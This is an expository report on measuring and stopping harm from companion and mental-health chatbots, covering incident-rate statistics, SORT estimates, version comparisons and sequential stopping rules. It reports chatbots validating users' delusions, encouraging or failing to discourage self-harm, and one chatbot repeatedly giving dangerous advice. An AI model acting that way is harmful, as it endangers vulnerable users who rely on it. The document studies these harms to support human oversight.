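When a study records no events, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* per conversation, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no events in 100 conversations is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. That result would be even less likely at a rate much above 3%, but any lower rate remains plausible.

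According to the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the event rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For AMIE's 100 conversations, that limit is 3%. If the companion chatbot needed a safety stop in 3% of its 10 million weekly conversations, it would need 300,000 stops a week, so a study with no events in 100 conversations can't rule out a large problem.

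When a study finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on which conversations it counts in the denominator. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, so the researchers put the upper limit for missed cases at 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But Ash could only have missed a case in those six conversations, and even if it failed in 39% of such conversations, a sample of six would still show no failures about 5% of the time.

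| Source | Sample | What did not occur | Upper limit of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campellone and colleagues | 81 users of the generative version | A serious adverse event | 3.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 conversations | A safety stop | 3% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 conversations on any subject | A crisis without crisis resources | 0.5% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 6 conversations about suicide or self-harm | A crisis without crisis resources | 39% (exact calculation, because the shortcut fails for small samples) |

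Even the 3% for AMIE holds only if the researchers tested a single system. After 50 conversations, they replaced the model with a faster one because replies had become slow. Each model therefore completed only about 50 conversations without recorded harm, which is consistent with a harm rate of up to about 6%.

To rule out the assumed rate of one serious event per 100,000 companion chatbot users a week, researchers would need to follow 300,000 users for a week and find no serious event that the chatbot had contributed to. They would certainly find some serious events with other causes, so they would have to assess the cause of each event or compare the total with the number in a group that did not use the chatbot.

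When a very large group reports no serious adverse events, poor detection can be the reason. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. The company had a safety committee with an outside doctor, a safety database and staff trained to process reports. But if users died by suicide at the background rate assumed earlier, 9 per 100,000 a year, about 11 would have died within a month of starting, even if Woebot was harmless. Those deaths would all have counted as serious adverse events, so the company almost certainly missed some.

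### Control groups, exclusions and supervision

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial in which 37% of the 322 people who used the AI and 38% of the 209 people in the control group reported an adverse event. The events included infections, injuries, anxiety and family conflicts, and none was serious. Only one of the AI group's 190 reports mentioned the app negatively. The trial gives good evidence against a large rise in everyday complaints, but it was far too small to detect a change in suicide attempts.

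These trials also left out many of the people an operator should worry about most. Five of the 21 studies reviewed by Olisaeloka and colleagues excluded people because of suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded those with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients whose main complaint was about mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. One patient raised such a problem during the conversation, and the researchers excluded them from the 100.

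The Sona study shows how much a rate depends on who can join. When most adults with a job or health insurance could take part, 13% reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm at the start. When the researchers also required symptoms of depression or anxiety, the share rose to 20.5%. An operator can't apply either figure to a companion chatbot without knowing how its users compare with the study's participants.

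Supervision lowers the rate of harm too. Clinicians supervised every Therabot reply, a doctor watched every AMIE conversation, and Sona's clinicians began trying to contact people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert. These results come from chatbots with staff ready to intervene, which most people who use a chatbot at night do not have. Even Sona's clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 people who triggered an alert in the second group. More than half of the other 99 later talked to the chatbot again, but that doesn't show they were safe.

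A trial can therefore give an operator a list of events to look for, a tested definition and a rough upper limit, but not the expected rate for an unsupervised product with no exclusions.

### Why raw incident counts mislead

Data from products in use cover the people whom trials exclude. But the number of reports depends on the amount of use, the risk of harm per conversation and the share of harm that people report. If use triples while the risk per conversation halves and people become twice as likely to report harm, reports triple even though each conversation is safer.

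*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. Raters found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The reports are useful evidence of what harm can look like, but they don't give a rate, because people chose whether to answer the survey and nobody knows how many others used a chatbot without harm. The number of reports also partly depends on how many people saw the survey.

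Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model counted two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two general entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described individual people.

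### An estimate for the United States

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method called SORT to separate harm from use. An analyst first writes a question that specifies four things:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk. In their worked example, this is conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** what makes the harm possible, here a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
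- **Risk event:** what to count, here a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** the period, here each calendar year.

The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods. No company publishes either number for the whole country, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them from partial sources. They took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to all of these users to estimate the number of relevant conversations.

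One estimate of harm, based on OpenAI's test results for successive models, is that ChatGPT gave a bad response in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% during August and September, and 8% from October.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 |

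Total harm rose by about two-thirds, while harm per conversation fell by 44%. SORT labels this combination "mitigating", meaning that use is growing but each use is becoming less dangerous. The label would be "escalating" if use and danger per use were both rising, "concentrating" if use were falling while danger per use rose, and "receding" if both were falling.

Mengesha and colleagues also simulated errors of a factor of about two in their harm figures and about one and a half in their exposure figures. The result was still "mitigating" in 58.6% of simulations, but it was "escalating" in 9.8% and inconclusive in 31.6%. These percentages depend on the error sizes the researchers chose, so they are a rough guide to how sensitive the result is to such errors.

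Separating the total from the rate is valuable because the two trends call for different responses. A regulator might conclude that OpenAI's changes had failed if it saw only the total, or miss an extra 1.6 million bad responses if it saw only the rate. But a bad response is a system failure, and SORT does not estimate how many people were harmed after receiving one.

### Do OpenAI's figures fit every operator?

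The estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions: that users of other chatbots are as likely to be at risk as ChatGPT users, and that other chatbots respond no better or worse than ChatGPT.

In the random sample of Ash conversations, 1% involved suicide or self-harm. In the second Sona group, 650 people's conversations produced 50 alerts in 30 days, or about 1.8 per 100 people a week, which is 12 times OpenAI's 0.15%. The numbers are not directly comparable because Ash's clinicians counted conversations rather than people, Sona's researchers had recruited people with symptoms, and both studies included suicidal thoughts without a plan. Still, the results suggest that products for distressed people have much higher rates than a general-purpose chatbot. A companion chatbot's rate may be in between.

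The rate of harmful responses also varies between models. Stamatis and colleagues gave the same prompts about suicide and self-harm to Ash and six general-purpose models. Ash gave a potentially harmful response 0.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 8.2%, DeepSeek V3 12.5% and Kimi K2 12.7%. Newer OpenAI models were not always safer, with rates of 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The differences are good evidence that one company's rate can't be used to estimate another's. They are weak evidence that Ash is the safest product, because most of the researchers work for Ash's maker and they tested the other models without the safety systems that companies add to their apps.

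Suppose ChatGPT had 65% of the 12 million relevant conversations in 2025 and improved as estimated, while every other chatbot continued to respond badly 60% of the time. There would then be 5.1 million bad responses instead of 4 million, and the rate would fall to 43% instead of 33%. If users of the other chatbots were also twice as likely to have a relevant conversation, there would be about 16 million such conversations instead of 12 million. The totals are therefore sensitive to assumptions about other chatbots, but the rate would still fall, though by less.

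The rate's greater weakness is that it depends on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. A 60% failure rate on hard cases could correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary conversations, which would make both 2.4 million and 4 million too high. The tests may also overstate the improvement between models, because they may not exaggerate every model's failures equally. A test made from an old model's mistakes will tend to make its successor look better, since the successor may make different mistakes that the test does not include.

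The SORT estimate is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT improved during 2025, but weak evidence about the number of bad responses nationwide. The companion chatbot's operator should use the same method with its own figures instead of OpenAI's. The operator already knows how many conversations took place, and clinicians can grade a random sample of the chatbot's real replies.

### Comparison groups that a deployment can supply

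An operator can compare groups of its own users, though it can't ask 2 million people to join a waiting list. The best time to do this is when it releases a new version. Scult and colleagues describe how Grow Therapy first tests a new version of its coaching chatbot on simulated conversations. If the new version passes, the company runs it alongside the current one and compares the two on measures of safety, quality and clients' progress.

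The hypothetical operator could give a new version to 200,000 randomly chosen users and keep another 200,000 on the old one. Suppose 0.05% of users on the old version have a new suicidality event of grade 3 or 4 each week, and the new version raises that rate by a fifth.

| Time since release | Events expected on the old version | Events expected on the new version | Chance of a gap this large if the versions were equally safe |
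|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 | 120 | About 18% |
| 4 weeks | 400 | 480 | Less than 1% |

The difference is unconvincing after one week but hard to dismiss after four. The figures in the last column apply to a single planned comparison. An operator that checks every week and reacts to the first large difference will raise more false alarms, unless it uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

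Deaths would be too rare to be useful for this comparison. At the assumed background rate, each group would have about 1.4 suicides in four weeks, so the operator couldn't distinguish even a doubling from chance. The operator has to compare more common events that often precede the worst ones, as well as grades of the AI's conduct in a sample of replies.

A comparison of two versions should assign whole users to a version rather than single conversations, because the effects of one conversation can carry over to the next. Reviewers should not know which version a user had. Both groups also need the same classifier, or a change in detection will look like a change in harm. A bias that is harder to remove is that people may disclose more to the new version if it seems more sympathetic, which would make it look more dangerous. A short wellbeing survey sent to random users in both groups would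 help to distinguish more disclosure from more distress.

Random assignment can be justified even when people's lives could be at stake, because the usual alternative is to give the new version to everyone at once. That exposes ten times as many people to an unknown risk and leaves nobody to compare them with. The operator can reduce the risk further by starting with a small group. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused recruitment while staff read every transcript.

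If a new version has already reached everyone, the operator can compare it with the period before release. This comparison is weaker because other things also change, such as the season, the news and the kind of people signing up. Small numbers can also make an improvement look more certain than it is. Stamatis and colleagues examined 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. In each batch, clinicians read suspected cases that the safety classifier had missed. Ash had failed to give crisis resources in 3 of the 45 cases they confirmed for September and in none of the 35 for December. If the failure rate had stayed at 3 in 45, there would still have been about a 9% chance of finding no failures in December. An operator can strengthen such comparisons by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks after each release, unless that version has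 a known danger.

A release is not suited to answering some questions, such as whether long hours of use are harmful. For these, the operator can match heavy users with light users who were similar when they joined. Suppose it has 100,000 of each, and 40,000 of the heavy users mentioned depression in their first week, compared with 10,000 of the light users. Suppose also that, regardless of how much they use the product, 0.5% of people who mentioned depression later have a crisis, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. There will then be 230 crises among heavy users and 95 among light users. Heavy use would appear to more than double the risk, although it has no effect in this example. The difference disappears if the operator compares heavy and light users separately among people who mentioned depression in the first week and among those who didn't.

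Matching works only for characteristics the operator has recorded, so it can't account for a bereavement that a user never mentioned. Collecting more health information to improve the match would intrude further on users' privacy. A gap between matched groups is therefore an unreliable estimate of harm by itself, but it is a reason to run an experiment, such as offering a random group of users a reminder to take breaks.

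Until the companion chatbot has its own data, its operator could use the earlier estimate of 3,000 users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. After the first four-week comparison, the operator should replace that estimate with the rate on the chatbot's old version. The record should state which event staff counted, whether they counted it per user or per conversation, the dates covered, and the classifier used. When engineers improve the classifier, they should run the new one on a stored sample of older conversations so that staff can adjust the expected rate on the day of the upgrade.

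## Setting the threshold for a stop

An operator that knows how many failures to expect still has to decide how many are too many. If the threshold is too low, the operator will stop the chatbot because of chance, and if it is too high, more people will be harmed before anyone acts. Statisticians have studied this trade-off in medical trials since the 1950s. An operator can use most of their methods, although a chatbot, unlike a trial, has no planned end date and its records of harm are less complete.

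### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the companion chatbot's operator compares two equally safe versions at a 5% significance level, so a single test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If staff run the test at the end of each of five weeks and act on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, because each test is another opportunity for a large gap to arise at random. Five independent tests would raise it to 23%, but these tests share much of their data, so their errors overlap.

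The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten checks raise the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Using a significance level of 1.07% at each check would bring the rate back to 5%. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the checks in the trial's protocol.

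Software companies have the same problem when they test two versions of a product on their users. In simulations of such tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false alarm rates above 8% with two checks and 11% with four, and an engineer watching a live dashboard checks far more often than that.

### Three boundaries for planned checks

The usual correction is to require stronger evidence at each check. Pocock's boundary uses the same stricter level every time. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle-Peto boundary uses 0.1% at every check except the last, which uses the ordinary 5%. Its overall false alarm rate is only approximately 5%.

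The table applies the levels in the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* to the earlier comparison of 200,000 users on each version. The expected number of new grade 3 or 4 suicidality events is 100 a week in each group. The number in brackets is roughly how many more events one group must have than the other.

| Check | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
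|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5% (28) | 1.58% (35) | 0.0005% (65) | 0.1% (47) |
| Week 2 | 5% (40) | 1.58% (49) | 0.13% (65) | 0.1% (66) |
| Week 3 | 5% (49) | 1.58% (60) | 0.85% (65) | 0.1% (81) |
| Week 4 | 5% (56) | 1.58% (69) | 2.28% (65) | 0.1% (94) |
| Week 5 | 5% (62) | 1.58% (77) | 4.17% (65) | 5% (62) |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a gap of 65 events, regardless of the week. If the new version doubled the rate, the gap would be about 100 after one week, enough to cross all three boundaries. If it raised the rate by a fifth, the gap would grow by about 20 a week and, on average, reach Pocock's boundary in week 3, O'Brien-Fleming in week 4 and Haybittle-Peto in week 5.

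These levels cover differences in either direction, so only about half of the false alarms would suggest that the new version is more dangerous.

Pocock's boundary looks best in this example, but a difference significant at the 3% level in the final week would not cross it, which many clinicians find hard to accept. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, compared safety rules in simulated trials of 50 and 200 patients. Pocock's was the least likely to detect a treatment that was too harmful, because it used at least half of its permitted false alarms on the first tenth of the patients. O'Brien-Fleming was the most likely to detect the harm, but it triggered stops late. Under both rules, more patients were harmed than under the alternatives. An operator should therefore compare rules by the number of people harmed before a stop, as well as by the chance of detecting a problem.

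### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) states that it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping too early for benefit can put a useless drug on the market, while stopping too early for harm delays a drug that might have worked, which is serious but usually easier to put right. The guidance also warns that repeated checks can falsely show harm as well as benefit, and says a board should sometimes establish the harm more precisely, such as when the treatment seems to be working.

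A boundary should require the operator to act once the evidence reaches it, but not forbid action before then. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, a chapter in an online textbook, argues that a monitoring board must be free to recommend a stop on medical judgment alone. Otherwise, a board could have to watch people come to harm while it waited for the difference to become statistically significant.

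The argument for stopping on weak evidence has limits with a chatbot. If the companion chatbot prevents some crises, stopping it by mistake could also lead to deaths. More drastic responses should require more evidence. The FDA lists measures short of ending a trial, such as excluding a higher-risk group, lowering the dose or telling participants about a new danger. Similarly, switching off a memory feature for new users should require less evidence than withdrawing the chatbot from 2 million people.

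### The PEPS trial

A trial of psychoeducation with problem-solving (PEPS) for personality disorder shows what can happen after a stop on limited evidence. A steering committee halted the trial in 2012. The programme offered up to four individual sessions about the disorder and 12 group sessions on solving problems with other people. *Psychoeducation with problem-solving (PEPS) therapy for adults with personality disorder* (McMurran, Crawford and colleagues, 2016) reports the final results. The researchers had enrolled 306 people, 90% of the planned number, and had assigned 154 to the programme and 152 to usual treatment alone. The committee also ended the therapy, but Duggan and colleagues note that it asked the researchers to keep collecting follow-up data.

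The later analysis neither confirmed nor ruled out the danger. People in the PEPS group had 24% more adverse events, mainly self-harm, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% fewer to 64% more. McMurran and colleagues warn that the records may be biased because they relied on participants or their clinical teams to report events. People in the programme had regular sessions where they could mention self-harm, and 73% of them completed the final follow-up, compared with 62% of the comparison group. The Health Research Authority's *PEPS Data Linkage Study* describes a planned follow-up project to clarify the programme's safety using central NHS records of deaths and hospital admissions.

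A difference between groups large enough to stop a trial often shrinks later, because a trial is more likely to cross its stopping boundary when chance has exaggerated the effect. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* illustrates this with simulated trials of a treatment whose true effect was 0.35. Among the trials that found a significant effect, the average estimate was 0.53. Operators should expect the same with a chatbot, so they should not use the failure rate on the day of the stop as their best estimate of the true rate.

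The PEPS decision was still reasonable. The committee could not know how the figures would develop, and stopping kept only 34 planned participants out of the trial. The programme also turned out to be no better than usual treatment at improving social functioning, so the people who missed it probably lost little. The decision would have been much harder to defend if the programme had worked well.

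### Checking after every failure

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows a check after every event, so it suits a service that runs all year better than boundaries for five planned checks. Factories used it for quality control during the Second World War. After each event, the tester divides the probability of the data under a raised event rate by their probability under the normal rate, and sounds an alarm when the ratio is high enough.

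*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests a reason the test never became common in medical trials. A trial has to end, but the test can continue indefinitely if the true effect lies between the two possibilities. This is much less of a problem for a chatbot, because its operator has to monitor it for as long as people use it.

Wald's test requires the operator to specify in advance the size of increase it wants to detect. A later version, the maximised test, compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If *k* is the number of events observed and *E* the number expected, its score is *k* ln(*k*/*E*) − (*k* − *E*) when *k* is larger than *E*. The alarm threshold has to be higher because the test picks the best-fitting rate after the data are in. Researchers in the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that links health care records,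 have used the maximised test to compare the number of illnesses after vaccination with the number they would normally expect. They can do this as the records arrive.

### A rule for the companion chatbot

The operator first chooses to count grave system failures, because suicides are too rare and have too many causes besides the system. A grave system failure is a reply with a conduct grade of 3 to a user in danger of severity grade 3 or 4, once two clinicians have confirmed both grades. The operator expects two a week and wants to detect a doubling to four. It accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling.

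If failures occur independently, the probability of each possible count follows the Poisson distribution. The ratio between the probability of *k* failures at the doubled rate and at the normal rate is 2ᵏ × e⁻ᴱ. Taking the natural logarithm gives a score that staff can calculate on paper:

score = 0.693*k* − *E*

Each failure adds 0.693 to the score, and each week subtracts 2. Wald's formula sets the threshold at ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01), or 4.50. At that score, the data are 90 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal rate. The operator could also require a formal review at 2.30, where the data are 10 times as likely under the doubled rate.

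| Time since the count began | Expected at the normal rate | Expected at the doubled rate | Failures that require a review | Failures that require a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 weeks | 6 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 weeks | 20 | 40 | 33 | 36 |

Ten failures in the first week would be strong evidence, because a chatbot with the normal rate would produce that many in only about one week out of 20,000. If the rate doubles, the score rises by about 0.77 a week and takes roughly six weeks to reach 4.50. In that time, the chatbot produces about 12 more grave failures than it would at the normal rate. An operator that finds this unacceptable could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

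The score also needs a lower limit. At the normal rate, it falls by about 0.61 a week, so after a safe year it would be near −32. If the rate doubled then, the alarm would take almost another year to go off. Wald's formula gives a lower limit of ln(0.10 ÷ 0.99), or −2.29. When the score reaches this limit, staff conclude that the rate is normal and start a new round from zero. The 10% chance of a miss applies to a single round, so a later round may still detect the increase.

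Restarting makes false alarms more likely over time, because each round has a 1% chance of one. At the normal rate, a round lasts three or four weeks on average. With about 14 rounds a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 13%. To keep that annual chance near 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 7.1, and detecting a doubling of the rate would take about nine weeks instead of six.

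Without restarts, the false alarm guarantee holds for as long as the test runs. When the failure rate is normal, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. His chance of ever reaching $90 is at most 1 in 90, however long he plays and however often he counts his money. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid. Staff can check it on a live dashboard and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. However, it reacts slowly to a problem that begins after a long safe period.

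Sequential methods could also help people outside the company. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht on detecting systemic harm from individual reports. A regulator with such reports but no access to the logs could use this kind of method to look for patterns.

Because the rule is set to detect a doubling, it can miss smaller increases. A rise of less than about 44% lowers the score on average, so it could go undetected for a long time. If the chatbot's failure rate rose by 24%, the final estimate in the PEPS trial, the rule would probably not trigger. To look for a 50% increase, the operator would use the score 0.405*k* − 0.5*E*. Detection would then take about 21 weeks, because smaller increases take longer to distinguish from chance.

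### How the rule can fail

The formula depends on the number of confirmed failures, which can change when the chatbot hasn't. Suppose the chatbot produces five grave failures a week and staff find and confirm 40% of them, or two. If the company then cuts its review team and the confirmed share falls to 20%, the true rate can double to ten a week while staff still confirm two, and the score would keep falling.

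Steady under-reporting does less damage. If staff always confirm 40% of failures, the confirmed count still doubles when the true rate does. But the operator has less data, so detection takes longer. If staff confirmed all five failures a week, the operator would detect a doubling in a little over two weeks instead of six.

A better classifier causes the opposite error. If it raises the confirmed share from 40% to 80%, staff will confirm four failures a week and the rule will probably require a stop within a couple of months, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Staff therefore need to adjust the expected number at every upgrade. They should also adjust it in proportion to use, so an increase from 10 million to 12 million conversations a week would raise it from 2 to 2.4.

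Slow reviews can hide an increase too. If clinicians take two weeks to confirm a failure, the latest count will be too low. Staff should either count only weeks whose reviews are complete or reduce the expected number to match the share of failures clinicians have normally confirmed by that point.

In the case of the 41-year-old man, the chatbot gave the same dangerous advice in 46 other conversations over about five weeks. If all 46 had counted as grave failures, they would have been more than twice the number needed for a stop. But staff found these conversations only when they searched the logs after his sister's email, so the count would not have included them.

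The expected rate may also be wrong from the start. If the figure of two a week comes from 20 failures over ten weeks, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 3.1 a week. At 3.1, the score would drift upwards and probably cause a false alarm eventually, even if nothing had changed. The 1% guarantee holds only if the expected rate is right, so the operator needs a longer record or a comparison group that still uses the old version.

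Failures can also come in clusters. One person who tests the chatbot's limits every night could produce ten failures in a week, so staff should count each user at most once a week. When the same fault affects different people, staff should count each person's failure separately, because the rule is meant to catch faults that endanger many people.

An outsider can check the rule only if the operator records it before the data arrive. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, lists an explanation of interim analyses and stopping guidelines among the things researchers should report. An operator could publish the event it counts, the expected rate and its source, the formula, both limits and the date of every change. It should also let independent clinicians grade a sample of the cases that staff did not confirm, since it could otherwise avoid a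 stop by confirming fewer failures.

### Uncertain rates and slow outcomes

A Bayesian rule handles an uncertain expected rate more directly. The operator starts with a range of plausible rates, updates it as failures occur, and stops when the probability that the true rate is too high passes a limit. The weight the operator gives to earlier experience can determine whether the rule triggers a stop. Suppose a new version produces seven grave failures in its first week. If the operator treats its earlier experience as worth one week of data, there is about a 98% probability that the new version's true rate is above two a week. If it treats that experience as worth five weeks, the probability is about 90%. A rule that stops at 95% would halt the new version in the first case but not the second.

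In simulations by Martens and colleagues, the rule was more likely to detect excess harm, and generally left fewer people harmed, when the starting estimate was given as much weight as data from a quarter of the trial's patients rather than from a single patient. But an operator that replaces its model should be careful about relying heavily on the old version's record, because the new model may behave very differently.

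Repeated checks raise the false positive rate of Bayesian rules too. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses* describes a trial design with a false positive rate of 19%, which fell to 9.8% when the researchers required a higher probability before declaring success. Martens and colleagues instead set the limit to keep the false alarm rate near 5%.

Some harms take weeks to appear, so an operator might follow new users for 30 days. A simple rule leaves out everyone who has not yet reached day 30. Martens and colleagues propose a method, TITE-Safety, that gives these users partial weight. A user who has reached day 12 without a serious event counts as 12/30, or 0.4, of a user. Anyone who has already had an event counts in full.

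In simulated trials of 50 patients, the expected rate of harm was 10% and the true rate was at least 25%. Partial weights reduced the number of people harmed by 5–8% when follow-up lasted 30 days and by 15–22% when it lasted 100 days. The chance of detecting the problem stayed about the same. The reduction was larger with long follow-up because more patients were partway through it at once. Pocock's rule was the only one that did not benefit.

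The weights assume that harm is spread evenly over the follow-up period. When the researchers simulated harms that tended to come early, the false alarm rate rose to between 5% and 7%. Some rules that assumed a constant rate of harm had false alarm rates above 10%.

Martens and colleagues also redesigned the safety rules for a trial of bone marrow transplants in 30 children with severe sickle cell disease. Doctors expected up to 15% of the patients to develop a severe immune reaction. The new Bayesian rule would halt the trial after four reactions among the equivalent of four to seven fully observed patients, but would require ten among all 30. With so few patients, even this rule would stop the trial only 60% of the time if the true rate were 30%, twice the expected level.

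An operator would need to adapt the method for people who leave. In a transplant trial, a patient who dies of another cause can no longer develop the reaction, so the method counts that patient in full. But a user who deletes the app can still come to harm afterward, so the operator should count only the days it observed that user. It should also consider that people may leave because they are getting worse.

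### When one case is enough for a review

Some events are so dangerous that a single case should trigger a stop. One crisis will rarely prove that the chatbot contributed to it, but the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, so single-case triggers should depend mainly on the chatbot's conduct.

Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before anyone has confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. Many dangerous replies from a chatbot meet all three conditions. The companion chatbot's operator could require a formal review within 24 hours of any of these events:

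- The chatbot encourages suicide or violence after a user has described a plan.
- It holds a sexual conversation with a user who has said they are under 18.
- A user dies within a week of a conversation with a conduct grade of 2 or 3.
- The crisis classifier or the link to the crisis line stops working.

The list of failures that trigger a formal review has to stay short. If it included every grave failure, the operator would hold about 100 reviews a year, and staff might soon treat them as routine.

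Reviewers would normally begin by replaying the conversation and searching for similar replies. The review need not lead to a stop, because one bad reply among 10 million conversations may be very hard to reproduce. If a crisis classifier breaks, however, the operator already knows that the fault affects everyone, so it should restrict open-ended conversations, without waiting for a statistical test, until engineers have fixed the classifier.

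### Monitoring standing conditions against a tolerance

None of these rules works well for a standing condition, such as mild dependence among thousands of users, because some harm is always present. For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances adapted from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline. For a chatbot, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution.

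Under the proposal, companies must first agree on definitions of harm and then measure it continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Sensible tolerances depend on both steps and might cover a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed limit for one type of harm.

The companion chatbot's operator could survey a random sample of users and collect 50,000 answers a month. Suppose that 3% of users, or 60,000 people, have dependence of grade 2 or higher. Chance alone would usually move the monthly result by less than 0.15 percentage points. The operator could then require a review in any of three situations:

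- The result exceeds 3.4% in a single month.
- It exceeds 3.2% for three months in a row.
- It reaches 4%, however slowly it got there.

An overall rate can hide changes within groups. Dependence could rise sharply among users under 25 and fall among everyone else while the overall rate stayed at 3%. The operator should check the main age groups separately and use stricter significance levels to allow for the extra tests.

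The strongest objection to a tolerance is that it makes the existing level of harm look normal. If the rate stays at 3%, the operator never has to explain why 60,000 people neglect sleep, work or friends because of its product. The method can also favour worse products. A chatbot that starts with a dependence rate of 6% could stay there without triggering an alarm, while one that rises from 1% to 2% would face a review.

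A moving baseline makes this worse. Suppose the operator compares each month with the average of the previous three, and dependence rises by 0.05 points a month. Each result would be only about 0.1 points above the baseline, so it probably wouldn't trigger an alarm. After two years the rate would be 4.2%, affecting another 24,000 people. With a baseline fixed at 3%, the rule for three months in a row would require a review after about seven months.

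Gomez and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that without agreed definitions and data, developers will set their own baselines. A fixed upper limit would also help. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to decide when a disruption becomes intolerable, which limits the harm itself and not only how fast it grows. For chatbots, a regulator or another independent body should set that limit, because an operator has an incentive to choose one just above its current rate.

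Monitoring for change is still worthwhile despite this objection, because it is the quickest way to notice that a new version has made things worse. But an operator also has to justify the level it starts from, for example by showing that it has tried reminders, shorter sessions and other measures that might reduce dependence. It also has to justify the expected number of grave failures in the stopping rule, since two a week is 104 a year, all of which count as normal under the rule. The operator should lower the expected number when the chatbot improves, and raise it only when use grows or detection improves.

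## Carrying out a stop and restarting

The operator needs to decide beforehand who will carry out the stop when the companion chatbot's score crosses its threshold, how much that person can switch off, what to tell the 2 million users and what would justify a restart. Existing law offers little help with any of these decisions.

### How rarely anyone interrupts the harm

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database to find out what, if anything, had stopped each system. Two language models from rival companies read the reports separately and answered the same fixed questions. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. In the remaining 1,213, the models agreed on what had stopped the system about 80% of the time, and Perez settled the disagreements under written rules. Nothing had interrupted the system in 972 of these cases (80%).

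Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations stopped systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34.

Perez counted a withdrawal after the harm was complete as no stop, so the 80% figure is not the share of harmful products that companies kept on the market. It could include a company that took down a chatbot the day after a user's death. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it would rarely include a stop that prevented harm.

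In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the authority or the technology was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of these, although that number depends heavily on how Perez classed deepfakes and similar content. For physical harm, technology was usually what was missing, in 51 of 64 cases. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly over self-harm or medical advice. An operator can always switch its chatbot off, so the missing technology was probably a way to recognise the danger in time.

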